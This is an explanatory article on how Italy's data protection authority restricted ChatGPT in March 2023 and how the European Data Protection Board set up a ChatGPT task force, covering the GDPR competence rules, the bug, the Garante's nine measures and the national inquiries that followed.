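# How the European Data Protection Board Founded Its ChatGPT Task Force in April 2023

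## What did Italy do, and why could it act alone?

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company blocked Italian users the following evening. The law allowed the Italian authority to act without its European counterparts. According to experts cited by The Independent, no democracy had previously imposed a nationwide ban on a mainstream AI service. On 13 April 2023 Europe's data protection authorities, meeting as the European Data Protection Board, agreed to set up a task force on ChatGPT to share information and cooperate.

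### The rules on who may act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It applies across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Whoever decides why and how to process such data is the "controller". A controller needs one of six legal bases, such as the person's consent, a contract with the person, or a "legitimate interest" of the controller's own that the person's rights do not outweigh. A controller must also tell people what happens to their data.

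Independent public bodies called supervisory authorities enforce the GDPR. Each country has one, and in Germany the states have their own as well. Italy's is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), run by a panel of four commissioners. The European Data Protection Board (the Board, or EDPB) consists of these authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The Board works to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently, while the national authorities investigate and fine companies.

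Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with customers in thirty countries does not have to deal separately with an authority in each, as it otherwise could. Article 55 makes every authority competent on the territory of its own country. But under *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016), if a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority leads on the company's cross-border processing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023), which the Board adopted two days before the Italian order, give the example of a food retailer that makes all decisions about its customers' marketing data at its headquarters in Rotterdam. The Dutch authority leads and coordinates any investigation with the others.

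Article 56 applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI was based in California. According to the Garante's press release of 31 March, which the legal publisher Otto Schmidt (2023) reproduced in English, the company had a representative in the European Economic Area but no establishment in the EU. A representative is a point of contact, and having one does not trigger the one-stop-shop.

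The fullest account of Italy's competence is in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision imposing a fine that a Rome court annulled in March 2026. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it, and the Garante held that OpenAI had done so from the day it released ChatGPT. OpenAI disputed the date, arguing that the launch was a free research preview and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the test is what the provider intends to offer, and that a free, easy-to-use website open to the whole world is enough to show that intention. Because the GDPR applied and OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, Article 56 did not apply, and each authority could act in its own country under Article 55.

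OpenAI had a better argument about Ireland. In March 2023 it was setting up a subsidiary there, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, and by its own account it formally created the company within days of learning of the bug described below. If registration were enough, the Irish authority might already have been the lead authority when Italy acted. The Garante, citing a 2019 opinion of the Board, replied that an establishment must be a real operation with a lasting purpose, not just a registered company. The Garante had an interest in defending its own jurisdiction, but OpenAI itself gave 15 February 2024 as the date from which the Irish company provided the service in Europe. The GDPR's preamble also supports the Garante's general reading. Under Recital 122, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122 UK GDPR*, an authority's competence extends to companies outside the Union that target people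 on its territory.

Until February 2024, any data protection authority in the European Economic Area could, like Italy's, open its own case against OpenAI without waiting for another.

### The bug of 20 March 2023

The Garante's interest in ChatGPT began with a fault in OpenAI's servers. OpenAI explained a few days later that the servers reused a pool of connections to a store of user data. If a request broke off after it was sent but before its answer came back, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could receive it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of requests that broke off.

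Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI also found that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details were the subscriber's name, e-mail address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and last four card digits. No full card numbers leaked. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else.

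A controller that suffers a breach like this must notify the competent authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI notified the Irish authority on 23 March and emailed the users who might have been affected, 440 of them in Italy. It did not notify the Garante because it assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante learned of the breach from the press, and later held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were involved. OpenAI had acted as though it already had a lead authority under the one-stop-shop, but legally it did not have one.

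### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. An internal rule of the Garante lets the president do this when a case is too urgent to wait for the panel to convene. The panel must then ratify the measure at its next available meeting, within thirty days, or the measure loses effect retroactively. The Garante's power to issue the order came from Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit data processing temporarily or permanently, including by banning it.

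The order is well under a thousand words long in the unofficial English translation, the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023). Stanzione gave four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no information to its users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT.
- What ChatGPT produced about people did not always match the facts, so the processing was inaccurate.
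- OpenAI did not check ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over, and younger children could therefore receive wholly unsuitable answers.

He concluded that OpenAI was in breach of Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR. These cover the general principles of processing, its lawfulness, children's consent, information given to the people concerned, and data protection by design (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*).

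The order, which the press called a ban, temporarily limited the processing of data about people in Italy. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and Stanzione did not prescribe how the company should comply. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, and failure to do so could bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2023) observed in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* that ChatGPT stayed reachable from Italy for most of 31 March. That evening OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and withdraw the service, as The Decoder (2023) reported, although the Garante is independent of the government. Blocking Italian users stopped new data from coming in, but it did not affect any data about people in Italy that OpenAI had already gathered from the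 web for training, though the order covered those people too.

### What lawyers objected to

The Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained on a mailing list that the reasons for such extraordinary urgency were unknown and did not appear in the order. A reply of 2 April, signed Antonio (2023), said the reason was probably the bug, since the Garante had mentioned it in its press release. The news agency AGI also reported that mention in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). But in the order, Stanzione referred only to "numerous media reports" on how ChatGPT operated. The Garante confirmed in 2024 that news of the bug had prompted its investigation.

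That explains why the Garante was looking at OpenAI in late March, but not why it acted so hastily. OpenAI had repaired the fault on the day it appeared, and none of the four grounds concerns the fault. In a press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante tied the end of the urgency to better information, tools for exercising people's rights and a proper legal basis. Those shortcomings had existed since the service launched. The panel met OpenAI by video call six days after 30 March, and Blengino's objection stands because neither the order nor the decision of 11 April gives a reason why the commissioners could not have met on 30 March itself.

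In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, the lawyer Etienne Wery (2023) criticized the order's reasoning as thin and rushed, and thought it missed the fundamental questions about AI under the GDPR. The order was certainly thin, since Stanzione gave most of the grounds only one sentence each and listed the five articles without matching them to the grounds.

The Garante supplied the missing detail in 2024 and narrowed its claims. OpenAI had published a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March 2023, but the Garante now objected that it was available only in English, that people signing up could not easily read it before entering their data, and that it contained nothing for people who did not use ChatGPT but whose data had gone into training. The Garante had earlier alleged "no appropriate legal basis"; it now said OpenAI had failed to prove that it had settled on one before launch. The earliest draft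 assessment OpenAI could produce was dated 24 February 2023. OpenAI contested much of this. It argued that, since launch, a pop-up had warned users that trainers might review their conversations, and users could opt out of training by writing to the company. It also maintained that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required an age check. The Garante accepted that no common standard for age checks existed, but held that companies still had to make a reasonable effort.

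These are real reasons, and they answer Wery on whether there was a case against OpenAI. They came nineteen months after the order.

Other critics thought the measure went too far. Experts quoted in ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* said it hindered innovation and distracted from legitimate privacy concerns. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) questioned its effectiveness and proportionality, as well as the lack of European coordination, which the authorities could address together.

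### Nine measures and a deadline

On 3 April, OpenAI asked for a meeting. Two days later Altman, the company's deputy general counsel Che Chang and its head of public policy met the panel by video. According to the Garante's statement, as quoted by Decode39, OpenAI said it already complied with the law but would improve transparency, the ways people could exercise their rights, and safeguards for children. OpenAI then sent letters on 6 and 7 April, with a request to revoke the order.

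All four commissioners met in extraordinary session on 8 April, the day before Easter. The news agency AGI reported in *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) that they took a first look at OpenAI's proposals. They also ratified Stanzione's order, well within the thirty-day limit. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), decision no. 114, then set out nine things OpenAI had to do.

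| | Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining the processing, its logic and people's rights, to users and non-users alike | 30 April |
| 2 | Offer non-users as well as users a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April |
| 3 | Offer a tool to have false personal data corrected or, where that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April |
| 4 | Link the notice where people can read it before they register | 30 April |
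| 5 | Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April |
| 6 | If relying on legitimate interest, give users a tool to object | 30 April |
| 7 | Put up an age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | 30 April |
| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May |

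The fifth measure covers only users' data. For non-users whose data OpenAI had collected from the web, the Garante demanded a notice and ways to object or ask for correction, but it did not decide whether the collection had a legal basis. It had raised that question in March and now left it to the continuing investigation.

OpenAI did not have to meet measures 8 and 9 before restoring the service. Under measure 9, it ran notices in two newspapers on 15 May without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which wrote three days later to express its "strong opposition". In September, OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, for age verification.

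In its decision of 11 April, the Garante promised to suspend the order from the day OpenAI had carried out measures 1 to 7, though some reports treated the decision as lifting the order. The next day the Garante said it would lift the limitation "only in that case". The order was therefore still in force when the Board met on 13 April, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. It was still unavailable on 25 April, as the legal scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2023) noted that day in *Generative AI needs more than a light touch*.

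On 28 April, two days before the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the seven conditions. It had published a notice on training, added forms for objection and erasure, and chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for training. On two points it had not quite done what the Garante asked. It was still studying how to correct false statements about people, and took requests by e-mail or form in the meantime. Its age gate turned away only users who said they were under 13, while those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent consented.

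The Garante accepted this, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day (Chan, 2023), four weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The authority acknowledged the company's "steps forward" and kept its investigation open, "also under the umbrella of the ad-hoc task force" (quoted in The Decoder), which the Board had set up by then.

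## What did the Board decide on 13 April 2023?

The Board set up the task force at its 78th plenary, a remote meeting with only two items of business. It settled a dispute about Facebook's data transfers to the United States, then heard a report from the Garante on ChatGPT. The Board gave the task force no powers and did not set out its tasks in any detail until nine months later.

### How ChatGPT got onto the agenda

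The Spanish supervisory authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), had asked the Board the week before to take up the subject of ChatGPT, according to Catalan News' *Spain's data protection agency investigating ChatGPT creators OpenAI* (2023). A spokesperson said in Reuters' *Spain's data regulator asks EU data protection committee to evaluate ChatGPT issues* that global processing that may significantly affect people's rights requires "coordinated decisions at European level". The AEPD announced its own preliminary investigation on the day of the plenary, without waiting for those decisions, as Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro reported in *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (2023).

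Sterling reported for Reuters on 13 April that the Board had added the ChatGPT item after Spain's request. The public agenda, however, listed it under "any other business" as "IT SA Update: ChatGPT", meaning an update from the Italian supervisory authority (EDPB, 2023). Timing may explain why it was listed there. The EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022) require that members receive the draft agenda for an ordinary plenary at least two weeks ahead. For the 13 April meeting, that deadline was 30 March, the day of the Italian order, so any request about the order was bound to come late.

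### The decision in the minutes

The members declared the discussion confidential, so outsiders know its outcome but not who argued for what. The main public record is the final minutes, the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). They are dated 24 May, when they were on the Board's agenda for approval (EDPB, 2023). For almost six weeks, the Board's press release was the only official account.

After the Garante's update, the members discussed why authorities should cooperate on such actions. They wanted to make GDPR enforcement consistent and to streamline it. Both aims make sense because OpenAI had no lead authority. Authorities in some thirty countries could each open a case, so the company could receive contradictory rulings on the same practice and would have to answer much the same questions repeatedly.

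The members then took three steps:

- They launched a dedicated task force to exchange information and foster cooperation on "possible enforcement actions about Open AI's Chat GPT".
- They left it to the Board's secretariat to find participants among the authorities interested in joining.
- They agreed to prepare a mandate on generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text or images, so that one of the Board's expert subgroups could work on it.

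Expert subgroups are standing groups of officials who prepare the Board's guidance and decisions. The members therefore kept enforcement against one company separate from general work on the technology.

The minutes record no vote on the task force, although they give an exact count for the Facebook decision. Under the Board's rules, members should seek consensus before voting, so probably nobody objected strongly enough to force a vote. This is not enough evidence to call the decision unanimous.

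### What the Board announced, and what the press made of it

The press release was mostly about Facebook. In two sentences at the end, the EDPB (2023) wrote that its members had discussed the Italian action against OpenAI, and that it would launch a task force to foster cooperation and exchange information on "possible enforcement actions conducted by data protection authorities". Unlike the wording in the minutes, that phrase does not mention OpenAI, so on its own it could cover action against any company. Only the headline, which announced a "task force on Chat GPT", ruled that out. But the phrase is clearer than the minutes that the authorities would be the ones to act. The Board left out its reasons, the search for participants and the planned mandate on generative AI.

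Neither text contains a list of members, the name of a chair, a deadline or a planned output such as a report. The Board could not give the task force power to investigate or fine, because under the GDPR those powers belong to the national authorities.

The Board had a more orderly way of creating a task force. Sixteen days earlier, according to JD Supra's *EDPB updates the guidelines*, its plenary had considered a formal request for a mandate to create one on the overlap between data protection, competition and consumer protection. The ChatGPT task force came out of an update under "any other business", two weeks after the event that prompted it, so the gaps in its founding texts are unsurprising.

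Some reporters gave the task force roles that the Board's members had not agreed on. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *European Data Protection Board launches task force to investigate ChatGPT* (2023) wrongly described a group that would investigate the service, and Gizmodo's *European Data Protection Board Launches ChatGPT Task Force* described one that would "monitor" it. An authority in the task force could investigate OpenAI only under its own national powers, and OpenAI was not accountable to the task force itself. Two days before the plenary, the Board had told Reuters that it was generally not involved in national investigations.

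### What the Board can do when there is a lead authority

The Facebook dispute, discussed in the first part of the same meeting, went very differently. Meta Platforms Ireland operates Facebook in Europe, so the Irish authority was the lead authority and drafted a decision on whether the company's transfers of personal data to the United States were legal. Under Article 60 of the GDPR, a lead authority must show such a draft to the other authorities concerned, and they can object. Several objected, and when the authorities could not reach a consensus, the dispute went to the Board under Article 65, which allows it to make a decision that binds them.

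The Board had to decide whether the Irish decision must include a fine, an additional order to bring the processing into compliance, or both. According to the EDPB's minutes, 27 EU members voted for the binding decision and one abstained. The two members present from outside the EU, which can state a position but have no vote, also supported it. The members also agreed that the compliance order would take effect on the day the Irish authority notified Meta of its final decision. The Irish authority then had at most a month to adopt that final decision on the basis of the Board's.

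The Board could not do this with OpenAI in April 2023, because the company had no lead authority to issue a draft decision that the other authorities could object to. If the Spanish authority disagreed with the Garante about the legal basis for training ChatGPT, for example, each could apply its own view in its own country.

### The formal tools that remained

The authorities still had some formal tools under Chapter VII of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016). Articles 61 and 62 set rules for cooperation between authorities. Article 63 introduces the "consistency mechanism", the procedures by which the Board gives opinions and settles disputes under Articles 64 to 66. Most of these rules do not depend on a lead authority.

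| Article | What it allows | Could authorities use it against OpenAI in April 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | One authority can ask another for information, an inspection or an investigation, and the other must reply within a month | Yes |
| 62 | Authorities can carry out joint investigations and joint enforcement | Yes, by agreement |
| 64(2) | Any authority can ask the Board for an opinion on a matter that affects more than one member state | Yes |
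| 65 | The Board can make a binding decision on objections to a lead authority's draft, on which authority should lead, or when an authority does not follow one of its opinions | Only if an authority had first disregarded an opinion |
| 66 | In urgent cases, an authority can depart from the usual procedures for up to three months, and can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or binding decision | Arguably, if another authority had failed to act where action was urgent |

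Italy did not need Article 66 for its order, because no one-stop-shop applied to OpenAI.

An opinion under Article 64(2) could have done the most to keep the authorities consistent with one another. The Spanish authority, or any other, could have asked the Board whether a company may rely on legitimate interest to train a model on personal data from the web. Under its rules of procedure, the Board must answer within eight weeks of receiving a complete file, and it can extend this deadline by six weeks. An opinion does not bind the authorities by itself, but if one of them does not follow it, another can take the matter back to the Board for a binding decision.

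The authorities had sensible reasons to wait. A request for an opinion needs a reasoned legal question, and in mid-April they knew little about how OpenAI handled personal data. The Garante was still waiting for the company to meet its conditions. But this lack of information was also a reason to use Articles 61 and 62, which exist to help authorities gather facts together. Because the discussion was confidential, it is impossible to tell whether the members rejected any of these tools or never considered them. Setting up a task force did not prevent an authority from using them later.

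### The legal footing of a task force

The minutes give no article as the basis for the task force. The best fit is Article 70(1)(u) of the GDPR, under which the Board promotes cooperation between authorities and the exchange of information and best practices. According to datenschutz notizen's *The EDPB releases report of the outcome*, the Board relied on that provision for an earlier task force on cookie banners.

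The task force had a light legal basis. The Board's rules of procedure, as amended in April 2022, have an article on expert subgroups. The Chair or at least three members can propose a subgroup, the Board appoints its coordinator for two years, and the subgroup works to an annual plan. The rules do not mention task forces. An authority could therefore join the ChatGPT task force or stay out of it, and Article 70(1)(u) gives the Board a duty but does not oblige any authority to share a file or follow a common position. Authorities still had to answer each other's requests under Article 61, whether or not either had joined.

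### Earlier task forces

The Board had created a task force before. *Thirty-seventh Plenary session* (EDPB, 2020) announced one to handle 101 identical complaints by NOYB, an Austrian privacy organisation. NOYB objected to websites that sent visitors' data to the United States by using Google and Facebook services. The EU's Court of Justice had just struck down the main legal arrangement for such transfers. The complaints went to authorities across the European Economic Area, and the task force was to analyse them and ensure close cooperation.

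Its report came out about two and a half years later, in the same month as the ChatGPT decision. EFDPO's *EDPB promotes consistent approach for 101 NOYB data transfers complaints* reproduces the Board's announcement, in which the Board said that the report's positions were not its own and did not prejudge any authority's analysis of a particular complaint. By then several authorities had ordered website operators to comply with the rules on transfers and, if necessary, to stop the transfers. So national authorities could still enforce the rules alongside a task force that had no powers of its own.

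The cookie banner task force shows more about how authorities handled disagreement. It also dealt with complaints from NOYB, which had drafted more than 500 of them in May 2021. *EDPB Publishes Report of Cookie Banners Taskforce* (Van Quathem, Oberschelp de Meneses and Valat, 2023) says that eighteen authorities took part and notes that the task force's report carries less weight than the Board's guidance. In that report, the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023), the participants described the conclusions they reached over thirteen meetings as a "common denominator". They all agreed that a box ticked in advance does not amount to consent. They disagreed on the more important question of whether a banner with an "accept" button must also offer a way to refuse. A "vast majority" thought so, but a few thought they could not find an infringement because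 the relevant EU directive does not expressly mention a "reject" option. The participants recorded both views without settling the question, and an authority in the minority remained free to apply its own view.

For both groups, the complaints identified the practices they had to assess, and they looked at one type of practice across many websites. The ChatGPT task force had to look at a single company and a new technology, and the members had not said which questions it should answer. Consistency also mattered more in its work because the authorities would be judging the same service, whereas two authorities that judge two cookie banners differently may be able to point to differences between the banners.

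### The mandate of January 2024

The Board returned to the matter nine months later, at its plenary of 16 January 2024. The agenda formally listed the "Confirmation of mandate of the ChatGPT Taskforce" together with the Board's work on generative AI (EDPB, 2024). A rapporteur presented a written note, and this time the members voted.

According to the minutes of the EDPB's *89th Plenary meeting* (2024), 17 EU members voted to keep the existing mandate as clarified in the note, two more than the 15 needed for a majority. Ten wanted to extend it to other generative AI tools, and one abstained. Among the three members from outside the EU, one supported the existing mandate and two supported the extension. Business Post's *EU data regulators split on proposal to expand powers of ‘ChatGPT taskforce’* included these three in its count of 18 to 12. The word "powers" in that headline is misleading,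 since the vote was about which products the task force would cover.

The members' arguments are not public, but there was a case both for a wider task force and for one limited to ChatGPT. The rules on training a model on personal data from the web are the same for every company, so a task force limited to ChatGPT would be settling general questions while considering only one product. But many other developers have an establishment in the EU and therefore a lead authority. The formal procedure already applied to them, and a wider task force would have overlapped with it.

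The members had agreed in April 2023 to prepare a separate mandate on generative AI, but it was still not ready. They now voted unanimously to have two expert subgroups, one on the GDPR's key provisions and one on technology, draft a request for the mandate.

They also decided that the task force should write a public report, which gave it the planned output it had lacked. That report, the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), lists the three tasks in the clarified mandate:

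- exchange information between authorities about their dealings with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement concerning ChatGPT;
- help authorities coordinate what they say publicly about that enforcement;
- quickly draw up a list of the questions that authorities should approach in the same way in their separate national cases.

Exchanging information was the task force's original purpose in April 2023, though the wording had changed from "possible" to "on-going" enforcement. Coordinating public statements was a new and modest task. Only the list of issues bore directly on consistency. The Board asked the task force to identify where authorities needed a common approach, but did not require them to adopt one.

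## Which authorities took part, and how was the decision received?

Every EU country's supervisory authority attended the plenary of 13 April 2023, and the Board published the attendance list. Attending did not make an authority a member of the task force, however, and no full list of members appears to be public. Several authorities announced their own inquiries into OpenAI, which they could do without being members.

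### Who attended the plenary

The EDPB's minutes list thirty members as attending: the authorities of the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Liechtenstein is the only country in the European Economic Area not listed. Germany has a single entry because its federal and state authorities share one seat on the Board. The European Commission, which may attend but not vote, was also present.

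An official at one national authority, who was not authorised to speak to the media, told Reuters that some attendees were policy experts who were there to discuss the subject, not to take decisions (Sterling (2023), in *Europe Data Protection Board creates task force on ChatGPT*). That may be a fair description of the ChatGPT discussion, but not of the whole meeting, because the members also adopted a binding decision on Facebook that day.

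### Who joined the task force

Authorities joined the task force voluntarily, and voluntary cooperation between them was normal. In 2023, their shared case system recorded 2,817 procedures for voluntary assistance, compared with 186 for formal assistance under Article 61 and five for joint operations under Article 62 (EDPB, 2024). The EDPB's annual report for 2023, which gives these figures, has one sentence on the ChatGPT task force and does not name its members.

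The best evidence of membership comes from the authorities themselves. King (2023) reported that the Spanish authority, the AEPD, posted on the day of the plenary that it would coordinate with its European counterparts through the new group. Two weeks later, the Garante said that its investigation would also continue under the task force. In a letter of 11 October 2023, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), wrote that the task force had met several times and that the authorities had agreed to harmonise their actions as far as possible and to coordinate "answers and scope" within it. The Dutch authority did not expressly call itself a member, but it very probably was one, because it knew what the group had agreed and had its own inquiry under way.

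*AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary of the task force's 2024 report by the Irish law firm William Fry, makes a much broader claim. It describes the task force as "comprising each EU supervisory authority" and gives no source. This would be true if every authority had volunteered, but the Board's decision did not require them to. The firm may have confused the task force with the Board, to which every national authority belongs.

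The wording of a Dutch government document can cause the same confusion. In Rijksoverheid's *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen* (2023), a minister answering questions from parliament wrote that all European privacy regulators, including the Dutch one, were represented "in dit samenwerkingsverband" ("in this cooperative body"). The minister more likely meant the Board, having used "samenwerkingsverband" for it two sentences earlier. The phrase could also be read as referring to the task force, because the sentence just before it is about the task force.

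Full participation would also have been unusual. Eighteen authorities took part in the cookie banner task force, and 25 joined the Board's 2023 coordinated inquiry into data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside organisations. The January 2024 vote on the ChatGPT task force's mandate does not show whether every authority took part either, because authorities voted as members of the Board. The law firm's claim is unproven, and the evidence makes it somewhat unlikely.

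France, Germany and Ireland probably joined the task force. Editorji's *AI bot ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* reports that authorities from all three countries approached the Garante within days of the Italian order to look for a common position. This shows that they wanted to coordinate before the task force existed, but does not prove that they became members.

### What the national authorities were doing

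On 13 April, the day the Board agreed to cooperate, Spain and France each announced its own case, and OpenAI received questions from Ireland.

The AEPD opened its preliminary investigation on its own initiative, over a possible breach of the GDPR. It said it supported innovative technologies such as AI, provided they fully respected the law (Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023)). Unlike Italy, Spain did not restrict the service while it investigated.

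The French authority, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), was responding to complaints and had received two by early April. Blocman (2023) reported in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* that on 13 April the CNIL announced a "review procedure" covering five complaints, including one from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament. In slides from June, Vallet (2023) of the CNIL noted that the complaints had come in since the Italian action and that a procedure was under way. The timing suggests that the Italian order encouraged people in France to complain, though the slides do not give the complainants' reasons.

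Ireland's part began earlier. By OpenAI's account, which the Garante summarised in its 2024 decision, the company told the Irish authority in its breach notification of 23 March how many people the bug might have affected in each EU country, including Italy. The Garante sent OpenAI questions about the incident on 4 April. The Irish authority's questions reached the company on 13 April, and it answered them on 27 April. The two authorities were therefore investigating the same breach separately, and OpenAI had sent the country-by-country figures only to the Irish one. The Board had just set up the task force to share this kind of information.

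A week after the plenary, the Irish commissioner, Helen Dixon, told a Bloomberg conference that generative AI needed regulation, but that authorities had to work out how to do it properly before rushing into prohibitions that "really aren't going to stand up" (Reuters' *Irish data regulator warns against rushing into chatbot bans* (2023)). Her office was still trying to understand the technology and the sources of its training data. Dixon was talking about bans, not the task force, and Italy's order was the obvious example. She also pointed out that there were thousands of similar products, which a case against OpenAI alone would not cover.

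Germany's position was harder to determine because it has so many data protection authorities. The federal commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, had said that Germany could follow Italy in curbing ChatGPT. But that decision would have fallen to the state authorities, which were responsible for ChatGPT, as Lutz Hasse, the data protection commissioner of the state of Thuringia, explained in a press release of 14 April. The state authorities were coordinating a joint review through the conference of federal and state authorities, so Germany's authorities had to agree among themselves as well as with their European counterparts.

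Hasse also wanted facts before any legal assessment. He said the authorities needed to ask OpenAI about its data sources, its algorithms and any data it passed to third parties with commercial interests. He called this a requirement of the rule of law and warned against hasty judgments. The Garante, by contrast, had restricted the processing first and sent OpenAI its first formal request for information five days later. Even so, Hasse was watching the Italian case and hoped that OpenAI's deadline there would bring more information by the end of the month.

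The German authorities, including those of Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, sent OpenAI a questionnaire, which Schleswig-Holstein's authority published on 19 April (DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*). OpenAI had until 11 June to answer. Marit Hansen, the commissioner for Schleswig-Holstein, told AFP that the authorities wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, and whether it had the risks under control (AFP's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023)). Baden-Württemberg's authority announced its own request for information on 24 April and said it was working towards a uniform European approach (Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data*).

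The Dutch authority followed on 7 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Watchdog Wants to Know How ChatGPT Handles Personal Data* (2023). It asked whether OpenAI trained its system on people's questions to ChatGPT, and how the company collected and used personal data from the internet. The authority was also concerned that ChatGPT could generate false or offensive statements about people, and that it was unclear how OpenAI could correct or delete them. In the same announcement, reproduced in Security Management's *AP vraagt om opheldering over ChatGPT*, it described the task force as a way for the authorities to exchange information and coordinate their actions.

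By then OpenAI had already answered some of these questions in Italy. On 19 May it told the Garante that it trained its model on publicly available internet data, licensed data, and material from users and the company's own trainers. It attached its impact assessment, the document Hansen had asked about. If the Garante shared that reply through the task force, the German and Dutch authorities could have read it before OpenAI answered them. Two months after the plenary, authorities were still sending OpenAI overlapping questions under their own names. That doesn't prove the exchange had failed, because they might have needed their own answers for their own cases.

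### Reactions to the task force

In a statement on 13 April, the Garante seemed to claim some of the credit for the task force. It said that Europe's authorities had decided to launch the group "a seguito" of its order, which can mean either "after" or "as a result of". It described the group's purpose in much the same words as the Board and reminded readers of the conditions it had just set for OpenAI.

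Spain's Federation of Consumers and Users, CECU (2023), credited the AEPD instead. The day after the plenary, CECU welcomed the Spanish investigation and wrote that the AEPD had raised the need for a joint discussion with the Board, which had started a working group "as a result". Both accounts are partly right. Spain had asked for the discussion, but the Board explained the task force in its annual report by citing the Italian enforcement action.

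Reuters expected more of the task force than the Board had announced. Sterling called it a "potentially important first step" towards a common policy on privacy rules for AI. Daily Sabah's *European privacy regulators set up ChatGPT task force*, based on the Reuters report, dropped the word "potentially" and called the announcement "a significant initial move". The more cautious Reuters wording was defensible, since authorities that compare their cases may come to interpret the law the same way. But the task force could not make rules, and the Board was planning its wider work on generative AI separately.

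The official who spoke anonymously to Reuters also talked mostly about policy. Member states hoped to align their positions, the official said, but this would take time. They did not want to punish OpenAI or make rules aimed at it, and were looking instead for general policies that "are transparent". The official was right about the time, as the Board took nine months to spell out the task force's tasks. The other remarks are hard to reconcile with the minutes, which show that the members set up the task force to cooperate on possible enforcement actions about OpenAI's product. The official may have been describing one authority's hopes, or the separate plan for work on generative AI. The remarks did not commit national authorities to refrain from punishing the company, and the Garante later imposed a fine, which has since been annulled.

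Privacy professionals paid more attention to the Italian case than to the task force. In a column that week, the IAPP (2023), an international privacy association, said the Garante's investigation would show whether existing European law was robust enough for regulators to assess AI properly. It also expected the case to inform negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which legislators hoped to finish that year. The column mentioned the task force in only one sentence, which began "In the meantime". This emphasis was reasonable in April 2023, because the Garante had legal powers and a deadline for OpenAI to meet, while the task force had neither.

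### Reactions to the Italian order and to ChatGPT itself

Much of the comment from those weeks concerned Italy's order. Blocman reported that France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking ChatGPT and preferred to regulate innovation so that it conformed to "the principles we hold dear". Barrot spoke for the government, and the CNIL, which is independent of it, went ahead with its review. OpenAI's statement that it already complied with the law also concerned the order, since it came eight days before the task force existed.

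The law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio made the criticism most relevant to the Board's decision when they objected to the lack of European coordination behind the Italian order. A task force could reduce that problem in later cases, but it still left each authority free to act alone.

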